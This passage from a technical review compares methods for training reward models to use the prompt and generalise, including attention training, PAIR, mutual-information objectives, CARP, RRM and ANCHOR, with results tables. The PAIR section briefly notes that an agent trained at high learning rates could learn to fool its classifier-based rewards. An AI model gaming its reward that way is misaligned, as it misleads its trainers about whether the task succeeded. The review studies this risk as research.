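| DecompX (traces each token through the network) | 57.5 | 57.8 | 81.3 |
| F1 on unfamiliar reviews (%) | 90.1 | 91.0 | 88.1 |

Training the top layer greatly changed its attention and improved transfer by about 0.9 points, but most other measures barely changed. Much of the improvement came from fewer runs generalising badly. Transfer got worse when the strict version made the classifier rely on the highlighted words, so the milder version's gain probably did not come from greater reliance on those words.

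This does not show that relying on relevant text is generally harmful. The strict version was extreme, and a few highlighted words may leave out context the classifier needs. Ferreira and colleagues also studied only sentiment, which has no second text to neglect. AttnRM acts on every layer, which makes it harder for a network to confine the change to the top layers. Even so, AttnRM's higher attention to the prompt on RMB is the same kind of evidence as the 78.6 in the table, because the training targeted the quantity the researchers then measured.

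### Tests on newer and larger models

The classifiers above are all encoders, but most reward models are decoders. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) compared two encoders, BERT and ModernBERT, with two decoders, Pythia and GPT-Neo. They trained last-layer attention towards human highlights on 14 versions of six classification tasks, with three seeds each. Average scores improved on six to eight of the 14 versions for each model, but the improvement was consistent across seeds on five versions for BERT, three for Pythia, two for ModernBERT and none for GPT-Neo.

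In one test of transfer, models had to identify whether sentences on new topics contained an argument. Attention training multiplied BERT's F1 by 1.14 on new topics and by 1.01 on familiar ones. Neither decoder benefited on new or familiar topics. The decoders' causal mask may make the highlights harder to use, but the networks also differ in their pretraining, and all four have only 110 to 160 million parameters. BERT's gains may therefore not recur in a Llama reward model, but these results don't rule them out.

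Kamp and colleagues cite 2024 work that trained attention in a larger decoder, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but the aim was to produce better explanations. Much recent work on large language models trains them on written explanations instead of training their attention. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) found that this improved results on unseen tasks more than training on labels alone, particularly for smaller models. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) found that written explanations helped on some difficult tasks but could distract models on simpler ones. These gains may come from the extra information in the text, so they cannot be credited to attention.

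### PAIR: attention as a signal of success

A model's attention might also help predict whether its own work is correct. *PAIR* (Kim, In and colleagues, 2026) uses attention to reward an agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for each step of a task that requires several calls to outside tools. Its reward model learns from steps labelled correct or incorrect, not from preference pairs.

PAIR has two small classifiers. The first predicts from the agent's hidden state whether a step is correct. The second combines that prediction with four statistics for every attention head: the largest weight, the spread of the weights, and the shares of attention on earlier text and on the current step. The second classifier is needed because hidden states were misleading after an earlier mistake. On test cases where a step either continued a mistake or corrected it, classifiers using hidden states did no better than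 chance, while one using attention did well.

Kim and colleagues then trained agents with 16 kinds of reward on two sets of tool-use tasks, GTA and ToolBench. Each agent in the table was tested on the set it was trained on. Scores are success rates in per cent, averaged over three seeds.

| Method | Basis of the reward | GTA | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | Final result | 18.5 | 38.8 |
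| LLM-as-a-judge | GPT-4o-mini's score for each step | 23.9 | 42.0 |
| Last-token | Hidden states | 13.7 | 38.4 |
| Mean-pooled | Hidden states | 18.0 | 39.2 |
| Multi-layer | Hidden states | 17.9 | 38.6 |
| CoE-C | Hidden states | 17.2 | 40.3 |
| Attention | Attention, last layer | 21.5 | 34.7 |
| Multi-Attn | Attention, all layers | 22.2 | 36.1 |
| Lookback-ratio | Attention | 18.1 | 39.3 |
| Head-entropy | Attention | 19.9 | 38.7 |
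| Hidden+Attn | Both, joined directly | 14.3 | 37.8 |
| IGPO | Probability of the known answer | 20.1 | 39.5 |
| TIPS | Probability of the known answer | 18.6 | 34.8 |
| Tree-GRPO | Comparison of alternative attempts | 19.3 | 39.4 |
| AT²PO | Comparison of alternative attempts | 18.7 | 38.1 |
| PAIR | Both, in two stages | 24.9 | 45.0 |

PAIR came first on both benchmarks, but its leads of 1.0 and 3.0 points over the judge are within the variation between seeds. GTA had only 53 scored tasks, and the team reported the best checkpoint from each run, which tends to inflate scores. Attention had no general advantage over hidden states. The two classifiers built on attention statistics beat all the hidden-state methods on GTA but lost to all of them on ToolBench, where they also did worse than rewarding only the outcome.

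The case for attention rests more on transfer. After training on GTA, PAIR again ranked first on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, followed by methods based on attention alone and then those based on hidden states alone. The ranking includes methods with no classifier to transfer, such as the outcome-only reward, so it evidently compares the trained agents. It therefore shows that attention-based rewards produced agents that did better on a new task, but not that the classifiers were more accurate there.

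Input size could also explain the difference. The last-layer attention classifier uses 112 numbers and the last-token classifier uses 3,584, while the training split has only 183 GTA tasks. A classifier with fewer inputs has less opportunity to memorise quirks of one dataset. Compressing the last-token classifier's hidden states to 112 numbers would test this.

PAIR supports using attention as an additional input when scoring a model's work. It does not show that changing a reward model's attention would make its scores more accurate, because an attention pattern can accompany good steps without causing them. Such a signal can also become unreliable when a model is trained to maximise it. At higher learning rates, the classifier-based rewards reached their limits within 100 training steps and task success dropped sharply. Kim and colleagues therefore chose a rate low enough that the agent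 would not learn to fool the classifiers during its 500 training steps.

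## Making reward depend on the prompt without training attention

The classifier experiments showed that a model can attend to the prompt without using it. Several research teams have therefore tried to make the reward depend on the prompt, or transfer better, without specifying where the model should attend. They change the training objective, the preference pairs, the hidden states or the architecture.

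### Measuring dependence with mutual information

Liu and colleagues, several of whom also co-authored AttnRM, proposed DARM in 2026. Dou and colleagues had attributed context neglect to low attention, but Liu and colleagues attribute it to data in which the quality of a response depends only weakly on the context. Ordinary training on such data encourages the reward model to ignore the context. DARM adds a term to the training objective that increases the mutual information between the context and the reward, given the response.

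Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If X is the context, Y the response, R the reward and H the entropy (a measure of uncertainty), then:

I(X; R | Y) = H(R | Y) − H(R | X, Y)

If we round rewards to a fixed number of digits, the last term is zero because a reward model always gives the same context and response the same score. The remaining term measures how much the reward of one response varies between contexts. For example, the mutual information is 1 bit if a response scores 2 in half of its possible contexts and −1 in the other half, and it is zero if the model uses a response-only shortcut.

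This quantity depends on the reward, so attention that never affects the reward cannot increase it. However, it can be high even when the context doesn't affect which response the model prefers. Suppose the reward is c(x) + s(y), where c is 0 in half of the contexts and 3 in the other half. The mutual information is again 1 bit, but the model ranks every pair by s alone. The Bradley-Terry loss does not discourage this, because c(x) cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. A mutual information term therefore needs some safeguard against the offset. Checking whether preferences reverse between contexts is a better test of its success than measuring how much the scores vary.

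Liu and colleagues report that DARM scored responses more accurately and consistently than strong baselines, both in-distribution and out-of-distribution, and produced better aligned policies.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) uses mutual information in the opposite way. Its method, DIR, reduces the information in the scores about unwanted attributes such as length, and increases the information about human preferences. DIR can remove relationships between scores and attributes that are more complex than a linear correlation, but developers have to know which attributes to remove. A reward model that no longer gives long answers higher scores may still score answers without using the prompt.

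### Separating the prompt's contribution

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) avoid the offset problem by working with the gap in reward between two responses. They first recalculated the reward gaps of a public reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, on training pairs after replacing each prompt with others from the same dataset. The gaps stayed centred on their original values.

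This result is compatible with Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's finding that wrong prompts lowered scores sharply. If two responses score 3.0 and 1.0 under their own prompt and 0.5 and −1.5 under a random one, both scores have fallen by 2.5, but the gap is still 2.0. The model has penalised both responses for being off topic, but the prompt has not affected its choice between them. A stable gap is not always a mistake, since a clear and accurate answer may still be better than a muddled one even when neither fits the prompt.

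Mao and colleagues split each gap into a prompt-free part, g, and a prompt-related part, which is whatever remains. They require that the prompt-related part favour neither response on average over the prompts that could have produced the pair. This means finding the g for which:

average over prompts x of σ(gap(x) − g) = ½

The left side falls steadily as g rises, so a binary search can find g without a second model. For most datasets, nobody knows how likely each prompt was to produce a given pair. Mao and colleagues therefore give the pair's own prompt a fixed weight p and divide the remaining weight equally among randomly chosen prompts.

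Suppose p is 0.5 and the gap is 3 under the pair's own prompt and −1 under every other prompt. Then g is 1, because σ(2) and σ(−2) average ½, and the prompt-related part is 3 − 1 = 2. If the gap is 3 under every prompt, g is 3 and the prompt-related part is zero. The split depends on the choice of p, and at p = 1 the whole gap counts as prompt-free.

During training, the method calculates g for each sampled pair and updates the reward model only on pairs where g is small or negative. It returns the others to the pool, where they get a limited number of further chances. The loss is still the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so the method changes only which pairs the model learns from and when. In effect, it concentrates training on pairs that a response-only preference fails to rank correctly. Those pairs probably include a disproportionate share of labelling errors, so the method could amplify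 noise. It also has to score each pair under several prompts, which adds computation.

Two experiments with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model tested the method on deliberately flawed versions of SHP, the Reddit dataset. In one, the chosen response was longer in 80% of pairs, and the reward model quickly learned to favour length when trained without the method. Prioritising pairs with small g raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 50.6% to 55.8%.

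In the other experiment, Mao and colleagues took half of the SHP pairs and added a copy of each with the preference reversed. The copy's prompt ended with an instruction to be as long or as short as possible, whichever favoured the originally rejected response. A model that used the prompt could satisfy both versions. But with ordinary training on this data, the model came to prefer the originally rejected responses and scored 46.4% on RewardBench, compared with 52.0% after training on the original pairs alone. Prioritisation brought accuracy back to 51.6% by favouring the original pairs, so this experiment shows resistance to misleading data more than better use of the prompt.

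The main experiments used 300,000 pairs from RLHFlow, a large collection of preference data, and averaged results over three training runs. RewardBench accuracy rose from 72% to 82% for Llama 3 8B and from 66% to 75% for Mistral 7B, with standard deviations of 1 to 3 points. Safety and Reasoning improved most (by 14 and 11 points with Llama, compared with 3 for Chat). RRM, a method that adds artificially mismatched prompts and responses to the training data, scored 77% with Llama and 70% with Mistral.

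Mao and colleagues chose the settings for their threshold on RewardBench itself, but this can explain little of the gain. In their robustness test, the four combinations of settings they tried scored between 70% and 72% after training on SHP, compared with 63% for the standard model.

They also used reward models trained on SHP to build preference data for a policy, with prompts from UltraFeedback. They evaluated the policy on AlpacaEval 2, which compares its answers with a reference model's. The length-corrected win rate was 30.5% with the standard reward model, 39.5% with RRM and 40.6% with the new method. The gap between the last two is within the variation between runs. When the reward models instead selected the best of 32 answers, the new method's lead over RRM was larger, at 44.7% against 41.1%.

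Mao and colleagues name the additive split as their main limitation. A real reward model may combine the two influences differently, so they use g to choose training pairs but do not use the prompt-related part as a reward. In a simulation where the reward was quality multiplied by length, g was still lower for most of the pairs that a length bias would misjudge. They do not report a preference-reversal test for the main models, so the gains on RewardBench could come from weakening shortcuts in general, without the model making better use of the prompt.

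### Recovering the prompt from the response

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that one should be able to infer the prompt from a response that addresses it. Its method, CARP, passes each response through Llama 3 8B and a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents hidden states with a few active features. A linear decoder then predicts the prompt's hidden state from these features. The squared error of this prediction, s, is low when the response reveals the prompt's intent.

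Lu and colleagues trained the decoder on 20,000 prompts with four responses each. Responses to the same prompt tend to share what the prompt asked for but differ in style, so the decoder should learn to ignore style. To check this, they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite good answers to be longer or more flattering without changing their content. The decoder's error was lower on the original than on the rewrite in 87.7% of cases. When trained on one response per prompt, the figure was 79.3%, and quadrupling the number of prompts raised it only to 83.3%.

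The decoder's errors then enter the reward model's loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) + k × (s⁺ − s⁻) )

If the chosen response has the lower error, the added term is negative, and the reward model must produce a larger gap to reach the same loss. If the rejected response has the lower error, the pair has less influence. After training, the reward model works without the decoder.

The best value of k was 32,000 for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and 64,000 for the 9-billion-parameter model. These values seem very large relative to the errors. In an example about tacos, the original answer has an error of 0.7713 and the wordier rewrite has an error of 0.7767. With k at 64,000, a difference of 0.001 adds or subtracts 64 inside the sigmoid, while reward gaps are usually a few units. If the code uses errors on the scale printed in the paper, pairs on which the decoder agrees with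 the label push the reward gap up at full strength, and most other pairs have almost no effect.

This matters because the decoder is no better than chance at identifying the response people prefer, picking it in only 48.7% of 300 pairs. Lu and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since the decoder adds information that the labels lack. But they prove that the ideal solution to their loss is the ordinary reward minus k × s. With k this large, s would decide nearly every ranking, and accuracy would fall to about the decoder's level. The trained models were far more accurate, so training must have stopped well short of the ideal solution, and the proof does not explain the gain.

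A refusal reveals less about a harmful prompt than a compliant answer does, so the decoder's error tends to be lower for compliant answers. As a safeguard, CARP switches the term off when the chosen response's error exceeds the rejected one's by more than a threshold of 0.005, which affects about 7% of pairs. The paper treats a threshold of 0 as the version without this safeguard, but under its formula, that setting switches the term off whenever the chosen response has the higher error. A threshold of 1.0 leaves the term on for practically every pair.

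At 2 billion parameters, the standard model scored 72.5% over all RewardBench pairs, and CARP scored 74.5% with a threshold of 0.005. Most of that gain remained with a threshold of 0, where the decoder's signal could only strengthen pairs whose labels it matched and CARP scored 73.9%. With a threshold of 1.0, where the signal applied to every pair, CARP scored 66.8%, nearly 6 points below the standard model. Training on errors shuffled between pairs would show whether the prompt information matters or whether emphasising some pairs over others is enough.

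For the 9-billion-parameter model, trained on 70,000 RLHFlow pairs, accuracy over all RewardBench pairs rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. It rose by 7.0 points on Reasoning and 5.5 on Chat-Hard, but fell by more than a point on both Chat and Safety. RRM scored 85.9%, about one standard error below CARP, and beat CARP on the smaller model. Lu and colleagues selected k on RewardBench, and the best value for the larger model was the highest they tried. When the reward model selected the best of eight answers, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose only from 48.3% to 49.9%.

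A more direct test compared two lengthened versions of the same answer, one that stayed on topic and one that drifted away from the question. The standard 9-billion-parameter model scored the on-topic version higher 50.0% of the time, no better than chance, and CARP did so 64.2% of the time. In a separate comparison of longer and shorter versions of an answer, CARP's preference rate was 48.0%, close to an even split, while the standard model's was 24.6%.

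Staying on topic is only part of answering well. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) illustrates the difference with a simplified example in which each response has a topic t and is either correct or incorrect. The context x affects which topics are likely, but the share of correct responses, b, is the same everywhere. An objective that distinguishes real pairings of context and response from random ones then learns the score:

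log [ p(t | x) × b / (p(t) × b) ] = log [ p(t | x) / p(t) ]

The quality factor b cancels, so if the context makes a topic five times as likely as usual, every response on that topic scores ln 5 = 1.61, whether it is right or wrong. A reward can therefore depend strongly on the prompt without measuring correctness. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their own score and rely on the preference labels to teach accuracy. Reward models may also need the least help with judging topic, since the best one on RewardBench 2 already rejected nearly all off-topic answers.

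### Pairs that a shortcut cannot fit

Developers can also keep the ordinary loss and change the data. The preference reversals in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* are one example. A response-only scorer gives the two responses the same gap d in both contexts, so its combined loss is:

−log σ(d) − log σ(−d)

This loss is lowest at d = 0, where it equals 2 × 0.69, the loss from guessing. A model can do better only by using the context. In most earlier datasets, the response that suits the context is usually also the one people prefer in general, so a model can do better than guessing without using the context.

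A reward model fine-tuned on the reversal data judged responses in context better than GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B did. Those are general language models, so the advantage may come partly from training on this kind of task rather than from the reversals. The approach also relies on the context stating the relevant criterion, which users often leave out.

The reversed copies in Mao and colleagues' SHP experiment also required the model to use the prompt, but ordinary training on them made the reward model worse on RewardBench. The added instructions were all about length and used one of two fixed sentences, so the model learned a narrow rule that didn't help elsewhere. Reversals probably need to cover many different criteria before a model learns to use the prompt in general.

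RRM uses mismatches instead of reversals. It pairs prompts with responses written for other prompts, and treats two responses as tied when neither was written for the prompt, so polish alone no longer raises the reward. Mao and colleagues object that training on artificial pairings can disturb the preferences learned from real pairs. The model also learns mostly about topic from these pairings, because a response to a random prompt is usually obviously irrelevant.

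Crome, a 2025 method, addresses quality more directly by rewriting responses. Its causal rewrites change an attribute that should affect the reward, such as factual accuracy, and its neutral rewrites change features that should not. Lu and colleagues say the causal rewrites strengthen the influence of the attributes they change. The simplified example in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* shows why this can help. If two responses share a topic and differ only in correctness, the topic cancels in the comparison and the model learns from the difference in correctness.

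The weak point is the editing, because a language model that introduces an error may also change the tone or length, and the reward model can learn to detect those changes instead. Someone also has to decide which attributes are causal, which can depend on the prompt. For example, brevity is irrelevant to many requests but essential when the user asks for one sentence.

### Keeping the pretrained representations

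Fine-tuning on one dataset may also cause poor transfer by damaging general features that the network learned in pretraining. GRM, a 2024 method, keeps the network's text-generation layer alongside the reward head and adds text-generation losses to the preference loss. Both outputs use the same hidden states, so these must remain useful for predicting text. Predicting a response well requires information from the prompt, so the added losses encourage the hidden states to retain it. But the reward head can still score responses without using that information.

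ANCHOR, the remedy that Le and colleagues proposed in May 2026, constrains the hidden states directly. It keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained network during training and penalises the distance between the two networks' hidden states. For one response, the penalty is:

D(x, y) = (1 / (d × n)) × Σₜ ‖hₜ − hₜ′‖²

Here n is the number of response tokens, d is the length of a hidden state, and hₜ and hₜ′ are the hidden states of token t in the trained and frozen networks. If a response has two tokens with hidden states of length 2, and training has moved them by (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.4), D is (0.04 + 0.16) / 4 = 0.05. The full loss for a pair of responses yᵃ and yᵇ is:

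loss = preference loss + λ × [ D(x, yᵃ) + D(x, yᵇ) ]

By default, the penalty applies to the last layer, which feeds the reward head. Another version applies it to layers halfway and three quarters of the way through the network. The penalty excludes prompt tokens and has no term that rewards using the prompt, so it can preserve what the pretrained network already extracted from the prompt but cannot teach the model to use more.

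Le and colleagues compared ANCHOR with three other ways of training a strong student on a weaker teacher's labels: plain training, training with an extra loss that encourages confident predictions, and SEAM, in which the strong model writes reasons to help the teacher choose labels. ANCHOR was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, which cover one raw gain, two OOD gains and two net transfer scores for each of 12 combinations of model family and training dataset. The net transfer score equals the OOD gain whenever the student at least matches its teacher on the source data, so many of the comparisons count the same result twice.

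Some of the improvements were large. With the anchor, which kept it close to the pretrained network, the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 beat its teacher by 4.69 points on UltraFeedback, whereas a student without the anchor had gained only 0.17. Its accuracy there was about 72.1%, level with the 71.9% of a Qwen model trained on the original labels. The anchor was not enough on Anthropic Helpful, where the same student scored 2.61 points below its teacher, even though it slightly beat that teacher on HelpSteer3.

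SEAM's results suggest that the pretrained network contains preferences that transfer. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 with SEAM scored 9.95 points higher than its teacher on Anthropic Helpful. This puts its accuracy at about 63%, compared with 61.0% for the model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels. But its accuracy on HelpSteer3 was 15.67 points lower than its teacher's. Relying more on the preferences already in the strong model improved transfer but reduced agreement with the preferences in the training data.

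These experiments do not show how much ANCHOR would help ordinary reward models, because every student learned from a teacher's imperfect labels. Anchoring the student to the pretrained network may help mainly by stopping it from copying the teacher's mistakes. Testing ANCHOR on the original labels would separate this benefit from better transfer.

### Reading both responses together

GRAM, a generative reward model from 2025, changes the architecture by taking the prompt and both responses in one input and outputting the preference as the probability of a verdict token. Unlike a model trained with interaction distillation, it has both responses as input at inference.

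GRAM was more accurate than a discriminative reward model on out-of-distribution data but less accurate in-distribution. SEAM showed a similar trade-off, which fits the idea that a model that judges by generating text relies more on what it learned in pretraining and less on patterns specific to one dataset. But GRAM also trains on unlabelled responses before training on preferences, so its better transfer may not come from processing the responses together.

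Mao and colleagues suggest that a model of this type may be less prone to preferences that don't depend on the prompt, because it processes the prompt and both responses together. They also note that its verdict can depend on which response comes first. Judging each pair in both orders reduces this bias but doubles the number of judgements. Comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 judgements, or 56 in both orders, while a scalar reward model needs only eight scores. For reinforcement learning, a pairwise judge also needs a reference answer or some way to convert its verdicts into scores.

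### Which gains can be compared

The table shows gains in accuracy over a standard reward model, in percentage points, except for ANCHOR, whose gains are over its weaker teacher. RewardBench figures are averages over its four categories. The last column gives RRM's gain where the same paper tested it with the same base model and training data.

| Method | Base model | Training pairs | OOD test | Gain | RRM's gain |
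|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnRM | Llama 3.1 8B | HH-RLHF | WebGPT, SHP, RMB | +1.9 | – |
| Interaction distillation | Llama 3 8B | HH-RLHF | RMB, RewardBench | +3.3 | – |
| Mao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | RLHFlow (300,000) | RewardBench | +10 | +5 |
| Mao and colleagues | Mistral 7B | RLHFlow (300,000) | RewardBench | +9 | +4 |
| Mao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | SHP | RewardBench | +9 | +4 |
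| Mao and colleagues | Mistral 7B | SHP | RewardBench | +9 | +3 |
| CARP | Gemma 2 9B | RLHFlow (70,000) | RewardBench | +2.3 | +1.3 |
| CARP | Gemma 2 2B | RLHFlow (70,000) | RewardBench | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| ANCHOR | Qwen3 8B | HelpSteer3 (teacher's labels) | UltraFeedback | +4.7 | – |
| ANCHOR | Qwen3 8B | HelpSteer3 (teacher's labels) | Anthropic Helpful | −2.6 | – |

The safest comparisons are between a method and RRM in the same row. The method that prioritises pairs beat RRM by 5 or 6 points in all four set-ups, with each result averaged over three runs. CARP's average score was about 1 point higher than RRM's, apparently from single runs.

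The rows for Mao and colleagues and for CARP aren't directly comparable, even though both use RLHFlow and RewardBench, because their standard models differ too much. The standard Llama 3 8B model in Mao and colleagues scored 72% after training on 300,000 pairs, while CARP's standard Gemma 2 2B model, a quarter of the size, scored 75.5% after training on 70,000. CARP's standard Gemma 2 9B model scored 83.1%, higher than the best result from Mao and colleagues. Part of the 10-point gain in Mao and colleagues may therefore come from starting with an unusually weak standard model.

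RRM's results also vary with the set-up. It raised accuracy on RewardBench's Safety category by 8 points with Llama 3 8B, but lowered it by 9 and 14 points with the Gemma models. Lu and colleagues had to change how RRM handles ties to fit their loss, which may explain some of the difference. Ranking the two newer methods by comparing each with RRM would therefore be unreliable.

AttnRM and interaction distillation were trained on the same dataset and both tested on part of RMB, but their standard models' scores differ on the harmlessness half. Neither method can be ranked against those trained on RLHFlow, which had different and often far more data. ANCHOR's rows can't be compared with any of the others because of the teacher's labels. The experiments behind the RLHFlow, SHP and HelpSteer3 rows did not include an attention-based method, so they can't show whether acting on the reward, the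 data or the hidden states works better than training attention.
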